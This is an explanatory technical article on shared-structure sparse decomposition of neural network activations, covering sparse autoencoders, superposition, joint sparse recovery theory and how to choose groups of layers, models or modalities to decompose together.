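# Shared-structure sparse decomposition of neural network activations

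## Sparse features, correlated activations and the idea of a shared support

Shared-structure sparse decomposition is a family of methods for studying how artificial neural networks work internally. A network converts each input into long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers try to break these vectors into parts that each have a recognisable meaning, and their standard tool handles the vectors from one layer of one model. But vectors from neighbouring layers, from successive versions of a model, or from a picture and its caption often resemble one another because they carry much of the same information. Shared-structure methods decompose such related vectors together, on the assumption that the same few parts are present in all of them.

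### Activation vectors and superposition

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. If $x_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the two outputs, then, leaving normalisation aside,

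$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (a_j + m_j).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a channel that all components read from and write to.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and have an equivalent network. Researchers therefore look for features in directions. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, for instance that a sentence is in French, and the working assumption is that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give an example from an image-recognition network, where the vectors for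 a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball add up to something close to the vector for a picture of both. The same was true across ten such examples, but not for the raw pixels. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, including features that occupy several dimensions at once, which show that the assumption is an approximation that holds in some settings.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent many more features than that by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere: when one is active, others appear slightly active too. Features that are rarely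 active rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues showed this with small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

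No one has proven that large language models also represent features in superposition. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which this happens even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They add that the decomposition methods described below can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

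### The sparse autoencoder

Compressing a vector into fewer dimensions normally destroys information. If the original vector was sparse, meaning mostly zeros, it is often possible to get it back. That result, from the theory of compressed sensing, is the reason to hope that superposition can be undone. In a neural network the feature directions are unknown as well, which makes the task one of sparse dictionary learning. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, state it as finding a matrix $D$, and for every activation vector $x$ a code $z$, such that

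$$x \approx Dz \quad \text{with} \quad \|z\|_0 \le k.$$

The matrix $D$ is the dictionary, and its columns are the decoder vectors. The number of columns is usually much larger than $d$. Each coordinate $z_i$ of the code is a latent. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature of the network, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

The support of a code $z$ is the set of its non-zero latents, $\{i : z_i \neq 0\}$, and L0, written $\|z\|_0$, is the size of that set. Two codes can both have an L0 of 32 and share no active latents.

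Classical methods search for $z$ anew for each $x$, which is too slow for the billions of vectors that a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with one pass through a trained encoder. In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder, decoder and training loss are

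$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, $W_{\text{dec}}$ corresponds to $D$, and the first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents. It replaces L0, which is unsuitable for gradient-based training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. However, the L1 penalty pulls every active latent towards zero, so the SAE underestimates how strongly a feature is present. Training can also lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking them and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The common way to prevent this is to fix the length of each decoder vector at one.

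TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input, setting the rest to zero. The user therefore fixes L0 directly, and the loss is reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also encountered the main practical problem with large dictionaries, which is dead latents, or latents that never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents were dead in their tests. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that makes dead latents reconstruct the leftover error. With these changes, only 7 per cent of latents were dead in the largest SAE.

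A fixed $k$ assumes that every token needs the same number of latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this assumption by keeping the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs. One of the paper's SAEs used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold so that the latents chosen for an input don't depend on the rest of its batch. The threshold is estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches.

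All of these encoders decide in one step which latents are active. Costa and colleagues note that one-step recovery is guaranteed only if the decoder vectors are close to perpendicular, and in their experiments on handwritten digits the one-step SAEs tended to learn decoder vectors like this. These encoders are therefore poorly suited to features whose directions are strongly correlated.

### Where correlated activations come from

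In the residual stream, the correlation follows from the architecture, since $x_{\ell+1}$ is $x_\ell$ plus the output of one more layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024) measured the cosine similarity between vectors at adjacent layers across ten million tokens, after subtracting each layer's mean. The vectors were similar, and more so in larger models.

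A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so the same text should produce related activations in both. There is less direct evidence of how closely they are related. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o and then continued its training on chat activations from ChatGPT-4o. It is reasonable to expect overlap between the two models, but this training does not measure it.

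An image and its caption may pass through different networks, and they share only part of their content. The caption "a dog on a beach" leaves out the weather, the breed and the camera angle, so some features of the image will have no counterpart in the text. However, Klindt and colleagues cite earlier work in which an SAE found latents that align visual and textual content.

A signal group is a set of correlated activation vectors decomposed together. The alternative is to train a separate SAE for each member and compare the results.

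### What separate dictionaries lose

If a feature persists through eight layers, eight separate SAEs will at best represent it with one latent each, at unrelated positions in their dictionaries. Researchers then have to match these latents, usually by comparing their decoder vectors by cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm can then select the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

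Residual connections make it reasonable to compare decoder directions by cosine similarity in adjacent layers. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, refer to earlier findings that most residual-stream features change little from layer to layer. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, warn that the organisation of the stream may drift over longer distances, so that similar directions no longer imply similar meanings. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that cosine similarity compares the directions in which two latents write but gives no information about whether they are active on the same tokens.

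A latent may also have no one-to-one partner. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an image model in which two layer-3 latents appear to contribute jointly to a layer-4 latent. Individually, they have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the layer-4 latent, and their combination has a similarity of 0.62. Another latent has a similarity of 0.68, so matching by cosine similarity alone would select it and miss the joint contribution.

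The larger difficulty is that SAEs differ even when trained on the same signals. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical activations, changing only the random initialisation. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared, compared with 42 per cent for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unmatched latents still had good explanations. A researcher who matches layer 10 to layer 11 and finds half the latents unmatched therefore cannot tell how much the network changed between the layers unless she also trains a second SAE on layer 10. Some of the encouraging results on cross-layer matching may need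 discounting for the same reason. One such study used the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose learned all started from the same random seed.

Later work makes the loss look smaller but does not remove it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only their decoder vectors. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and together spanned much the same subspace in each run, which suggests that the SAEs divided that subspace in different ways. Stability also depended on the sparsity rule. BatchTopK was as unstable as TopK, while an L1-trained SAE with similar L0 had almost no unstable latents but explained 83 per cent of the variance,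 compared with 89 per cent.

Joint training removes the need to match latents within a signal group, but a second joint run with a new seed can still learn a different dictionary.

### Two features at three layers

In an invented example of what we can assume in a joint code, two tokens both contain features A and B, and each token's activation vector has two dimensions.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
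|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| First token, strengths of A and B | 2 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 5 |
| First token, activation vector | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (8, 3) |
| Second token, strengths of A and B | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 10 |
| Second token, activation vector | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (10, 6) |

Three separate SAEs that work perfectly learn six latents. Matching succeeds for A. For B, the decoder vectors at layers 2 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, below the threshold of 0.7. B's vector at layer 3 is closer to A's vector at layer 2 (0.8). The analyst would report B as one feature that ends at layer 2 and a new one that begins at layer 3.

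An SAE may also learn a mixture of features instead of the individual features. If A and B often occur in the ratio 4 to 1 at layer 2, a single latent along (4, 1) reconstructs their combination by itself, with an L0 of 1 instead of 2 and an L1 penalty of about 4.1 instead of 5. The layer-2 SAE could learn this mixture while the layer-1 SAE learns A and B separately, in which case there is no correct match between their latents.

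A joint decomposition numbers the latents once, say 1 for A and 2 for B, and gives each latent a decoder vector at every layer. If the support is shared, it is {1, 2} at all three layers, though the strengths can differ between layers. The method selects two latents for each token, whereas the separate SAEs make six selections in total. The incentive to merge A and B remains, but a merged latent would now apply to all three layers, so the layers would remain comparable.

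It is easy to run together three different claims about such a group.

**Same direction** means that a feature's decoder vectors can differ only in length from one signal to another. A meets this condition and B does not.

**Same support** means that the same latents are non-zero in every signal. The recovery theorems for jointly sparse signals assume this. Both tokens in the table satisfy it, even though B changes direction. A third token in which A has strengths 0, 3 and 3, because the network does not compute A until layer 2, would violate it although A's direction never changes.

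**Same code** means that each latent has one value for the whole group, and the decoders account for any fixed difference between layers. The crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one code and a separate encoder and decoder for each layer or model, makes this assumption. B satisfies it. With decoder vectors (0, 1), (0, 1) and (4, 3), its value is 1 for the first token and 2 for the second. A violates it because its strengths are 2, 4, 4 in one token and 2, 2, 2 in the other, and no single set of decoder lengths fits both. A same-code method can still reconstruct A exactly, but only by splitting it into two latents, one with decoder lengths 1, 1, 1 and one with 0, 1, 1. The mistaken assumption therefore adds a latent but causes no reconstruction error. A single token would not reveal the problem, since decoder lengths can fit any one pattern of strengths.

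In an experiment by Lawson and colleagues, the first claim holds by construction and the second largely fails. They trained one SAE on the residual-stream vectors from every layer, so each latent has the same direction at all layers, and they expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Individual latents were active at many layers over many tokens, but for any one token a latent was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token. Translating all layers into a common coordinate system beforehand did not change this result. However, their method treats each layer's vector as a separate training example, and the loss does not reward a latent for staying active across layers. The network may therefore have kept the feature while the SAE represented it with different latents at different layers.

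## When a shared support makes sparse recovery easier

Engineers working with antenna and microphone arrays relied on shared supports long before interpretability researchers did. Their sensors record the same few sources at different strengths, and they want to identify which sources are present. The theory developed from this work assumes a known dictionary, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn one. When the dictionary is known, the theory can be used to calculate exactly how much additional signals help.

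### The multiple-measurement problem

Suppose that a group contains $L$ signals, each a vector of $m$ numbers. Place them side by side as the columns of a matrix $Y$, and let $A$ be a known dictionary with $n$ columns, where $n$ is larger than $m$. The multiple-measurement problem is to find the matrix $X$ with the fewest non-zero rows that satisfies

$$Y = AX.$$

Each column of $X$ is the code of one signal, and each row contains the values of one latent across the group. *Rank Awareness in Joint Sparse Recovery* (Davies and Eldar, 2010) counts a row as non-zero if the latent is active in at least one signal, and $k$ is the number of non-zero rows. The theory therefore needs slightly less than a fully shared support, because a latent may be inactive in some signals as long as few latents are active anywhere in the group.

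If $k$ is too large, several matrices $X$ fit the same signals. The limit on $k$ depends on the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. A dictionary with two parallel columns has spark 2. Any $m+1$ vectors in $m$ dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most $m+1$.

For a single signal, the code is sure to be unique only if $k < \mathrm{spark}(A)/2$. If two codes with $k$ non-zero entries produced the same signal, their difference would combine at most $2k$ columns into zero, which is impossible when $2k$ is below the spark. For several signals, Chen and Huo showed in 2006 that a weaker condition is enough:

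$$k < \frac{\mathrm{spark}(A) - 1 + \mathrm{rank}(Y)}{2}.$$

The rank of $Y$ is the number of linearly independent signals in the group. Davies and Eldar proved that the condition is also necessary, in the sense that whenever it fails for some rank, there is an $X$ of that rank that the signals do not determine.

For a dictionary with spark 11, $k$ can be at most 5 if all the signals are multiples of one another, because their rank is 1, the same as for a single signal. With five linearly independent signals, $k$ can be as high as 7. The rank cannot exceed $k$, because $k$ columns span at most $k$ dimensions. When the rank equals $k$, the condition reduces to $k < 10$, so up to 9 latents can be active. Additional signals therefore help only if the relative strengths of the active latents vary from one signal to the next.

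A dictionary with four columns in three dimensions is enough to show this:

$$a_1 = (1,0,0), \quad a_2 = (0,1,0), \quad a_3 = (0,0,1), \quad a_4 = (1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}.$$

Any three of these columns are independent, so the spark is 4. The signal $(1,1,0)$ equals both $a_1 + a_2$ and $\sqrt{3}\,a_4 - a_3$, so either pair could have produced it. Adding a second signal $(2,2,0)$ does not resolve the ambiguity. If the second signal is instead $(1,2,0)$, only $a_1$ and $a_2$ can produce both signals, because every combination of $a_3$ and $a_4$ has equal first and second coordinates.

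Ambiguous signals such as $(1,1,0)$ are rare. Davies and Eldar point out that for almost all dictionaries, almost all codes with $k$ non-zero entries are unique when $m \ge k+1$, even with one signal. Guaranteeing uniqueness for every such code from one signal requires $m \ge 2k$. For a group of signals whose rank equals $k$, $m = k+1$ is enough for that guarantee, and the user can measure the rank directly from the signals.

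### A penalty on whole rows

Finding the fewest non-zero rows by trial would mean testing every set of $k$ columns, which is impossible for large dictionaries. The usual substitute is the L2,1 norm, which adds up the Euclidean lengths of the rows:

$$\|X\|_{2,1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{L} X_{ij}^2}.$$

Suppose two signals have the codes $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The first latent has the values 3 and 0 across the group, the second has 0 and 4, and the L2,1 norm is $3 + 4 = 7$. If the codes are instead $(3,0)$ and $(4,0)$, the first latent has the values 3 and 4, whose L2 norm is 5, and the second latent is zero for both signals, so the L2,1 norm is 5. The L1 penalty is 7 in both cases, so it does not favor a shared support.

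The preference is clearest for small values. Once a latent has the value 3 in one signal, giving it a small value $\varepsilon$ in another adds about $\varepsilon^2/6$ to the norm, while activating an unused latent at the same strength adds $\varepsilon$. The norm does not force the supports to agree, and a row such as $(3,0)$ is still possible if it fits the data better. The penalty is also called L1/L2 or the group lasso, and group-sparse autoencoders for paired images and text use it in training.

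The L2,1 norm has the same bias as the L1 penalty. In the algorithm that Fan, Wang and Huang (2014), in *Enhanced Joint Sparsity via Iterative Support Detection*, use to minimise it, each step replaces a row $r$ by

$$\max\big(\|r\|_2 - t,\; 0\big)\,\frac{r}{\|r\|_2}$$

for some threshold $t$. Rows shorter than $t$ become zero in all signals at once, and longer rows keep their direction but lose length. With $t = 1$, the row $(3,4)$ becomes $(2.4, 3.2)$, although it belongs to a latent that really is active. Fan and colleagues reduce this bias by solving the problem once, removing the penalty from the rows that are clearly non-zero, and solving it again.

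Their experiments also show that when all the non-zero values in a code have the same size, this procedure brings an improvement for several signals but not for a single signal, where true and false detections look alike. They explain that the true detections fall on the same rows in every signal, while the false ones fall on different rows, so the true rows stand out once the values are combined.

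### Simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit

The other common approach builds the support one latent at a time. Simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP) extends orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard single-signal algorithm, to a group of signals. It keeps a residual $R$, the part of the signals that the chosen latents do not yet reconstruct.

1. Set $R = Y$ and start with an empty support.
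2. Score every column $a_i$ by the length of $a_i^\top R$, which combines its correlations with all the residual signals, and add the column with the highest score to the support.
3. Fit all the signals again by least squares, using every column in the support, with separate values for each signal.
4. Subtract the fit from $Y$ to get the new residual, and return to step 2 until the residual is small enough or the support has $k$ members.

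The signals vote together in step 2 and are independent in step 3. The result is a shared support with free magnitudes. In the four-column example, where the true support is $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first round gives these scores:

| Signals in the group | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 | $a_4$, wrong |
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) | 1.41 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.08 | $a_2$, right |
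| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1.1, 0) | 1.41 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.67 | $a_4$, wrong |

With one signal, the algorithm then chooses $a_3$ and ends with the wrong pair, which fits the signal with no error. With the second signal $(1,2,0)$ added, it chooses $a_2$, then $a_1$, and stops. In the last row, the two signals are linearly independent, so the uniqueness condition holds and only one pair of columns fits them, yet SOMP still starts with the wrong column.

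### Which algorithms use the rank

Davies and Eldar proved that this failure is general. If a support contains any code that orthogonal matching pursuit can get wrong at its first step, one can copy that code across the group and change the copies slightly to raise the rank as high as one likes. SOMP still fails, because the small changes hardly affect its scores. Davies and Eldar call such algorithms rank blind. The same argument applies to minimising the L2,1 norm, although the two methods fail on different problems. For example, L2,1 minimisation recovers the right pair in all three rows of the table, because moving weight from $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $a_3$ and $a_4$ always increases the norm.

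Methods that use the rank depend only on the subspace that the signals span, not on how strongly the signals point in each direction within it. The simplest is a version of MUSIC, an algorithm from array processing. When the rank equals $k$, the signals span the same subspace as the active columns, and a column is active exactly when it lies in that subspace. In the last row of the table, the two signals span the plane of the first two coordinates. The columns $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie in this plane and $a_4$ is 0.58 away from it, so the method finds the right support.

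MUSIC's guarantee doesn't hold when the rank is below $k$. For that case, Davies and Eldar proposed a pursuit algorithm that replaces the residual in step 2 with an orthonormal basis for its span. With that change alone, each correct choice lowers the rank of the residual by one, but representing the residual may still require all $k$ original columns. The algorithm also projects the chosen column out of the remaining ones and rescales them to unit length, so that the number of columns required falls along with the rank.

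They compared the methods on random dictionaries with 256 columns in 32 dimensions. SOMP was reliable only up to $k = 11$, even with 32 signals. The full rank-aware pursuit succeeded up to $k = 23$ with 16 signals and up to $k = 31$ with 32. With $k$ fixed at 16, the success rate of SOMP levelled off at about 80 per cent as signals were added. *Compressive MUSIC* (2010) criticises the rank-aware pursuit for using greedy steps throughout when the rank $r$ is below $k$. Its own criterion can identify the last $r$ members of the support without greedy steps.

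All these simulations were free of noise. In the last row of the table, the two signals are so similar that the smaller singular value of $Y$ is about 2 per cent of the larger one, and a little noise would hide it. Davies and Eldar recommend discarding small singular values before estimating the rank, which here might leave rank 1. Activations from adjacent layers pose the same difficulty, because the similarity that makes a shared support plausible also means that the second layer adds little information to the first.

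### Gains in the average case

Most groups are not close to the worst case. Eldar and Rauhut (2009), in *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation*, confirmed that if L1 minimisation fails on some code, L2,1 minimisation fails on any number of copies of it. They then analysed how often L2,1 minimisation fails, assuming that the non-zero values are random and independent.

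Their condition concerns how well the active columns can imitate an inactive one. For a support $S$ and a column $a_\ell$ outside it, let $A_S^{+} a_\ell$ be the coefficients of the best least-squares imitation. Worst-case guarantees require the absolute values of these coefficients to sum to less than 1. Eldar and Rauhut require only that their Euclidean length be at most some $\alpha$ below 1. In the four-column example, the coefficients for $a_4$ are 0.58 and 0.58. Their sum is 1.15 and fails the first test, but their length is 0.82 and passes the second. Under the weaker condition, the probability of failure is at most

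$$n \exp\!\Big(-\frac{L}{2}\big(\alpha^{-2} - \log \alpha^{-2} - 1\big)\Big).$$

The bound falls exponentially with the number of signals $L$. For a dictionary with 10,000 columns and $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound exceeds 1 at 8 signals, so it is useless there. It is 2.5 per cent at 16 signals and less than one in ten million at 32.

The theorem depends on the values varying independently between signals. That may be reasonable for sensors that receive unrelated mixtures of the same sources, but a feature that is strong at layer 10 is usually also strong at layer 11. Eight layers therefore help less than eight independent signals would, and the bound does not show how much less. The theorem also does not establish which algorithm to use. Eldar and Rauhut obtained better bounds for L2,1 minimisation than for SOMP, but SOMP often did better in simulations.

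### Three models of joint sparsity

A common support is one of several ways in which a group can be jointly sparse. Baron, Duarte and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Compressive Sensing*, consider sensors that each measure a different code $x_j$ through a matrix of their own. They write every code as $x_j = z_C + z_j$, where $z_C$ is common to the group and $z_j$ belongs to one signal. Three choices for these parts give three models:

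| Model | What the codes have in common | What differs | Numbers to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSM-1 | A sparse part with the same values | A sparse part for each signal | $K_C + \sum_j K_j$ |
| JSM-2 | The positions of $K$ non-zero values | The values | $LK$ |
| JSM-3 | A part that is not sparse | A sparse part for each signal | $n + \sum_j K_j$ |

Here $K_C$ and $K_j$ are the numbers of non-zero values in the common part and in the $j$th individual part. Outdoor thermometers illustrate JSM-1, because sun and wind affect all of them while shade affects only some. Microphones that receive the same tones with different delays and volumes illustrate JSM-2. Cameras inspecting a manufactured part for defects illustrate JSM-3, because each picture is complicated but the pictures differ in only a few places.

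JSM-2 assumes the shared support of the multiple-measurement problem. JSM-1 is closer to a shared code with some exclusive latents added, which reduces the number of values to recover. Suppose eight signals have 25 active latents each. If 20 of these are common with equal values, JSM-1 has $20 + 8 \times 5 = 60$ values to recover. JSM-2 still has $8 \times 25 = 200$, but the 25 shared positions have to be found only once.

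In JSM-3, signals can't be recovered separately from fewer than $n$ measurements each. But if two signals have the same dictionary, subtracting one from the other removes their common part and leaves a sparse difference.

JSM-1 saves more measurements when the common part is larger. Baron and colleagues simulated pairs of codes of length 50, with 15 non-zero values across the common and individual parts. When 11 of the 15 were common, joint recovery needed about 30 per cent fewer measurements than separate recovery. When the common part was small, joint recovery needed almost as many as separate recovery, because it does not make exclusive latents easier to find. One of their lemmas shows that their joint L1 method can recover an individual part only if that signal's own measurements would be enough to recover it alone.

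The split between common and individual parts can also be ambiguous. Suppose a latent has the value 3 in one signal and 5 in the other. These values could be a common 3 with an extra 2 in the second signal, a common 5 with $-2$ in the first, or two individual values with no common part. Each description uses two numbers, so sparsity alone does not distinguish between them.

### When supports overlap only in part

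If the supports differ, a penalty that favours a shared support can do worse than ignoring the group. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, calculated when this happens for the block L1/L-infinity norm. This norm is like the L2,1 norm but uses each row's largest absolute value instead of its Euclidean length, so the row $(3,4)$ contributes 4 instead of 5.

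They studied two noisy signals with $s$ active latents each, of which a fraction $\alpha$ are active in both. The entries of the dictionaries are independent Gaussian numbers. Under these conditions, the joint method needs about

$$m = (4 - 3\alpha)\, s \log\big(n - (2-\alpha)s\big)$$

measurements per signal to recover both supports. With more than this it almost always succeeds on large problems, and with fewer it almost always fails. The alternative is the lasso, which is least-squares fitting with an L1 penalty, applied to each signal separately. It needs about $2s\log(n-s)$. Apart from small terms, the ratio of the two is $(4-3\alpha)/2$.

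With complete overlap, joint recovery needs half as many measurements as the lasso. The two methods need the same number at an overlap of $\alpha = 2/3$, so with 32 active latents per signal, at least 22 would have to be shared for the joint method to need fewer. At an overlap of one half, it needs 25 per cent more, and with no overlap it needs twice as many. In simulations with up to 512 latents and overlaps from 0.1 to 1, recovery began to succeed at almost exactly the number of measurements the formula predicts.

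Some of the harm comes from the norm itself. If a latent has the value 3 in the first signal, it can take any value between $-3$ and 3 in the second without increasing the norm, including values that only fit noise. The L2,1 norm does increase with such values, though very little when they are small, and its break-even point need not be two-thirds. The two-thirds threshold is also not an exact result for groups of more than two signals. For L2,1, Negahban and Wainwright cite related work in which the gain can be as large as the number of signals.

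Exact overlap is uncommon in practice. Palangi, Ward and Deng (2015), in another paper titled *Distributed Compressive Sensing*, mention that supports can differ because of noise or because cameras view different scenes. They trained a recurrent neural network to use the unexplained parts of the earlier signals to predict which latents are likely to be active in the next one, so each signal gets its own support. This did much better than SOMP on two real datasets, but it requires training examples with known codes.

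### Stacking the layers of a network

In the multiple-measurement problem, all signals have the same dictionary and the magnitudes are free. A crosscoder makes the opposite choice, with one code $z$ and a decoder $D_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. Placing the activation vectors on top of one another gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ \vdots \\ x_L \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} D_1 \\ \vdots \\ D_L \end{pmatrix} z.$$

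This is a single-signal problem with a taller dictionary, so the ordinary condition requires $k$ to be less than half the spark of the stacked dictionary. The rank of the group no longer matters, and recovery becomes easier only if the stacked dictionary has a larger spark than the separate ones.

The spark can grow because a set of latents is dependent in the stack only if the same coefficients cancel at every layer. Suppose two latents have the same decoder vector, $(1,0)$, at layer 1, but $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ at layer 2. If both are active at strength 1, the layer-1 activation is $(2,0)$. It would be the same if only one were active at strength 2, so no method could separate them using layer 1 alone. In the stack, their decoder vectors are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$, which are independent. The stacked activation is $(2,0,1,1)$, and the only code that produces it is $(1,1)$.

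If the decoders were identical at both layers, the second layer would copy the first and the latents would remain inseparable. The latents can be separable even if their directions do not change between layers. If both keep the direction $(1,0)$ but the second has length 2 at layer 2, the stacked vectors are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,2,0)$, which are also linearly independent. Eldar and Rauhut similarly note that with L2,1 minimisation, even worst-case guarantees improve when each signal has a different dictionary.

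Two latents that are separable in theory may still be hard to separate in practice. When all decoder vectors have unit length at every layer, the cosine similarity of two stacked vectors is the average of their per-layer similarities. Two latents that are identical at seven layers and perpendicular at an eighth therefore have a stacked similarity of 0.875. Only the eighth layer distinguishes them, and a moderate reconstruction error there would remove that information. Since most residual-stream features change little between adjacent layers, stacking neighbouring layers may help less than the number of layers suggests.

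### Learned dictionaries and one-step encoders

Every guarantee so far assumes that $A$ is known and that the signals are exactly, or almost exactly, sparse combinations of its columns. The guarantees do not apply when an autoencoder learns the dictionary, because more than one dictionary can fit the data even if each gives unique codes. Two training runs could learn different dictionaries that both meet the spark condition, and the condition would give no reason to think that either set of latents corresponds to the network's features.

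The ReLU removes some ambiguities because it makes latents non-negative. In the four-column example, the alternative code for $(1,1,0)$ has $a_3 = -1$, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce.

A standard encoder needs a separate analysis because it applies only one linear map and a threshold, whereas SOMP revises its residual after every choice and L2,1 minimisation takes many steps. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees for such an encoder when the dictionary $W$ is known, the encoder is its transpose and every latent is either 0 or 1. Recovery succeeds if the estimate $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$ has the same support as $x$.

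When a dictionary's columns are spread as evenly as possible and there are many more latents than dimensions, the encoder recovers every support of up to about $\sqrt{d}/2$ latents in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is 4,096, that is about 32. If the support is random and recovery only has to be very likely, the limit rises to the order of $d/\log n$. In one illustration with 50 latents in 25 dimensions, the encoder correctly recovers a support of six, although the theorem guarantees recovery of every support only up to size three.

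If the decoders at eight layers were independent random matrices, the stack would behave like a dictionary in $8d$ dimensions. The results above suggest that a one-step encoder's worst-case limit would then rise by a factor of about $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, and its limit for random supports by a factor of about eight. Decoders at neighbouring layers of the residual stream are far from independent, so both factors are upper estimates for a network.

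## Choosing which activations to decompose together and what to assume they share

A joint decomposition starts with choosing which activation vectors to put in a signal group and what to require of their codes. A bad choice can be hard to notice, because reconstruction may remain good even when latents are active for layers or models that lack the corresponding feature.

### Candidate signal groups

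| Signal group | Why features should be shared | When they would not be |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of one model, at the same token | Each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place | The group includes the first layer, which mostly encodes the token itself, or the last, which encodes the prediction |
| Versions of one model | Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights | Fine-tuning adds an ability or reorganises the later layers |
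| Checkpoints of one training run | Each checkpoint develops out of the one before | The checkpoints are far apart |
| Modalities, such as an image and its caption | Both describe the same scene | A detail appears in only one of them |
| Neighbouring tokens | Topic, language and sentence structure continue from word to word | The feature concerns a single word or punctuation mark |
| Transformed copies of an input | The content usually survives a rotation or a flip | The transformation changes the content, as when a 6 becomes a 9 |

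For layers, the sharpest break comes at the start of the network. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counts latents at adjacent layers as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.3. In GPT-2 small, 86.8 per cent of latents at layer 0 had no match at layer 1, but only 16 per cent of those at layer 1 had no match at layer 2. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 82.8 and 51.9 per cent, falling below 5 per cent at later layers. The paper attributes the break to layer 0 encoding the identity of the token before attention moves information between positions. The last layers also differ from the middle ones. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that latents active on a large share of tokens represent structure in early layers, meaning in middle layers and the coming output in the last layers. A group of middle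 layers is therefore safer to decompose together than a group that spans the whole network.

Layer depth also matters when the grouped activations come from two versions of a model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a base model with a version tuned by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The direction that separates reasoning from factual recall was stable in the early layers but shifted in the middle and late ones. Activations for individual examples also changed most in those later layers, so the tuning affected more than that one direction.

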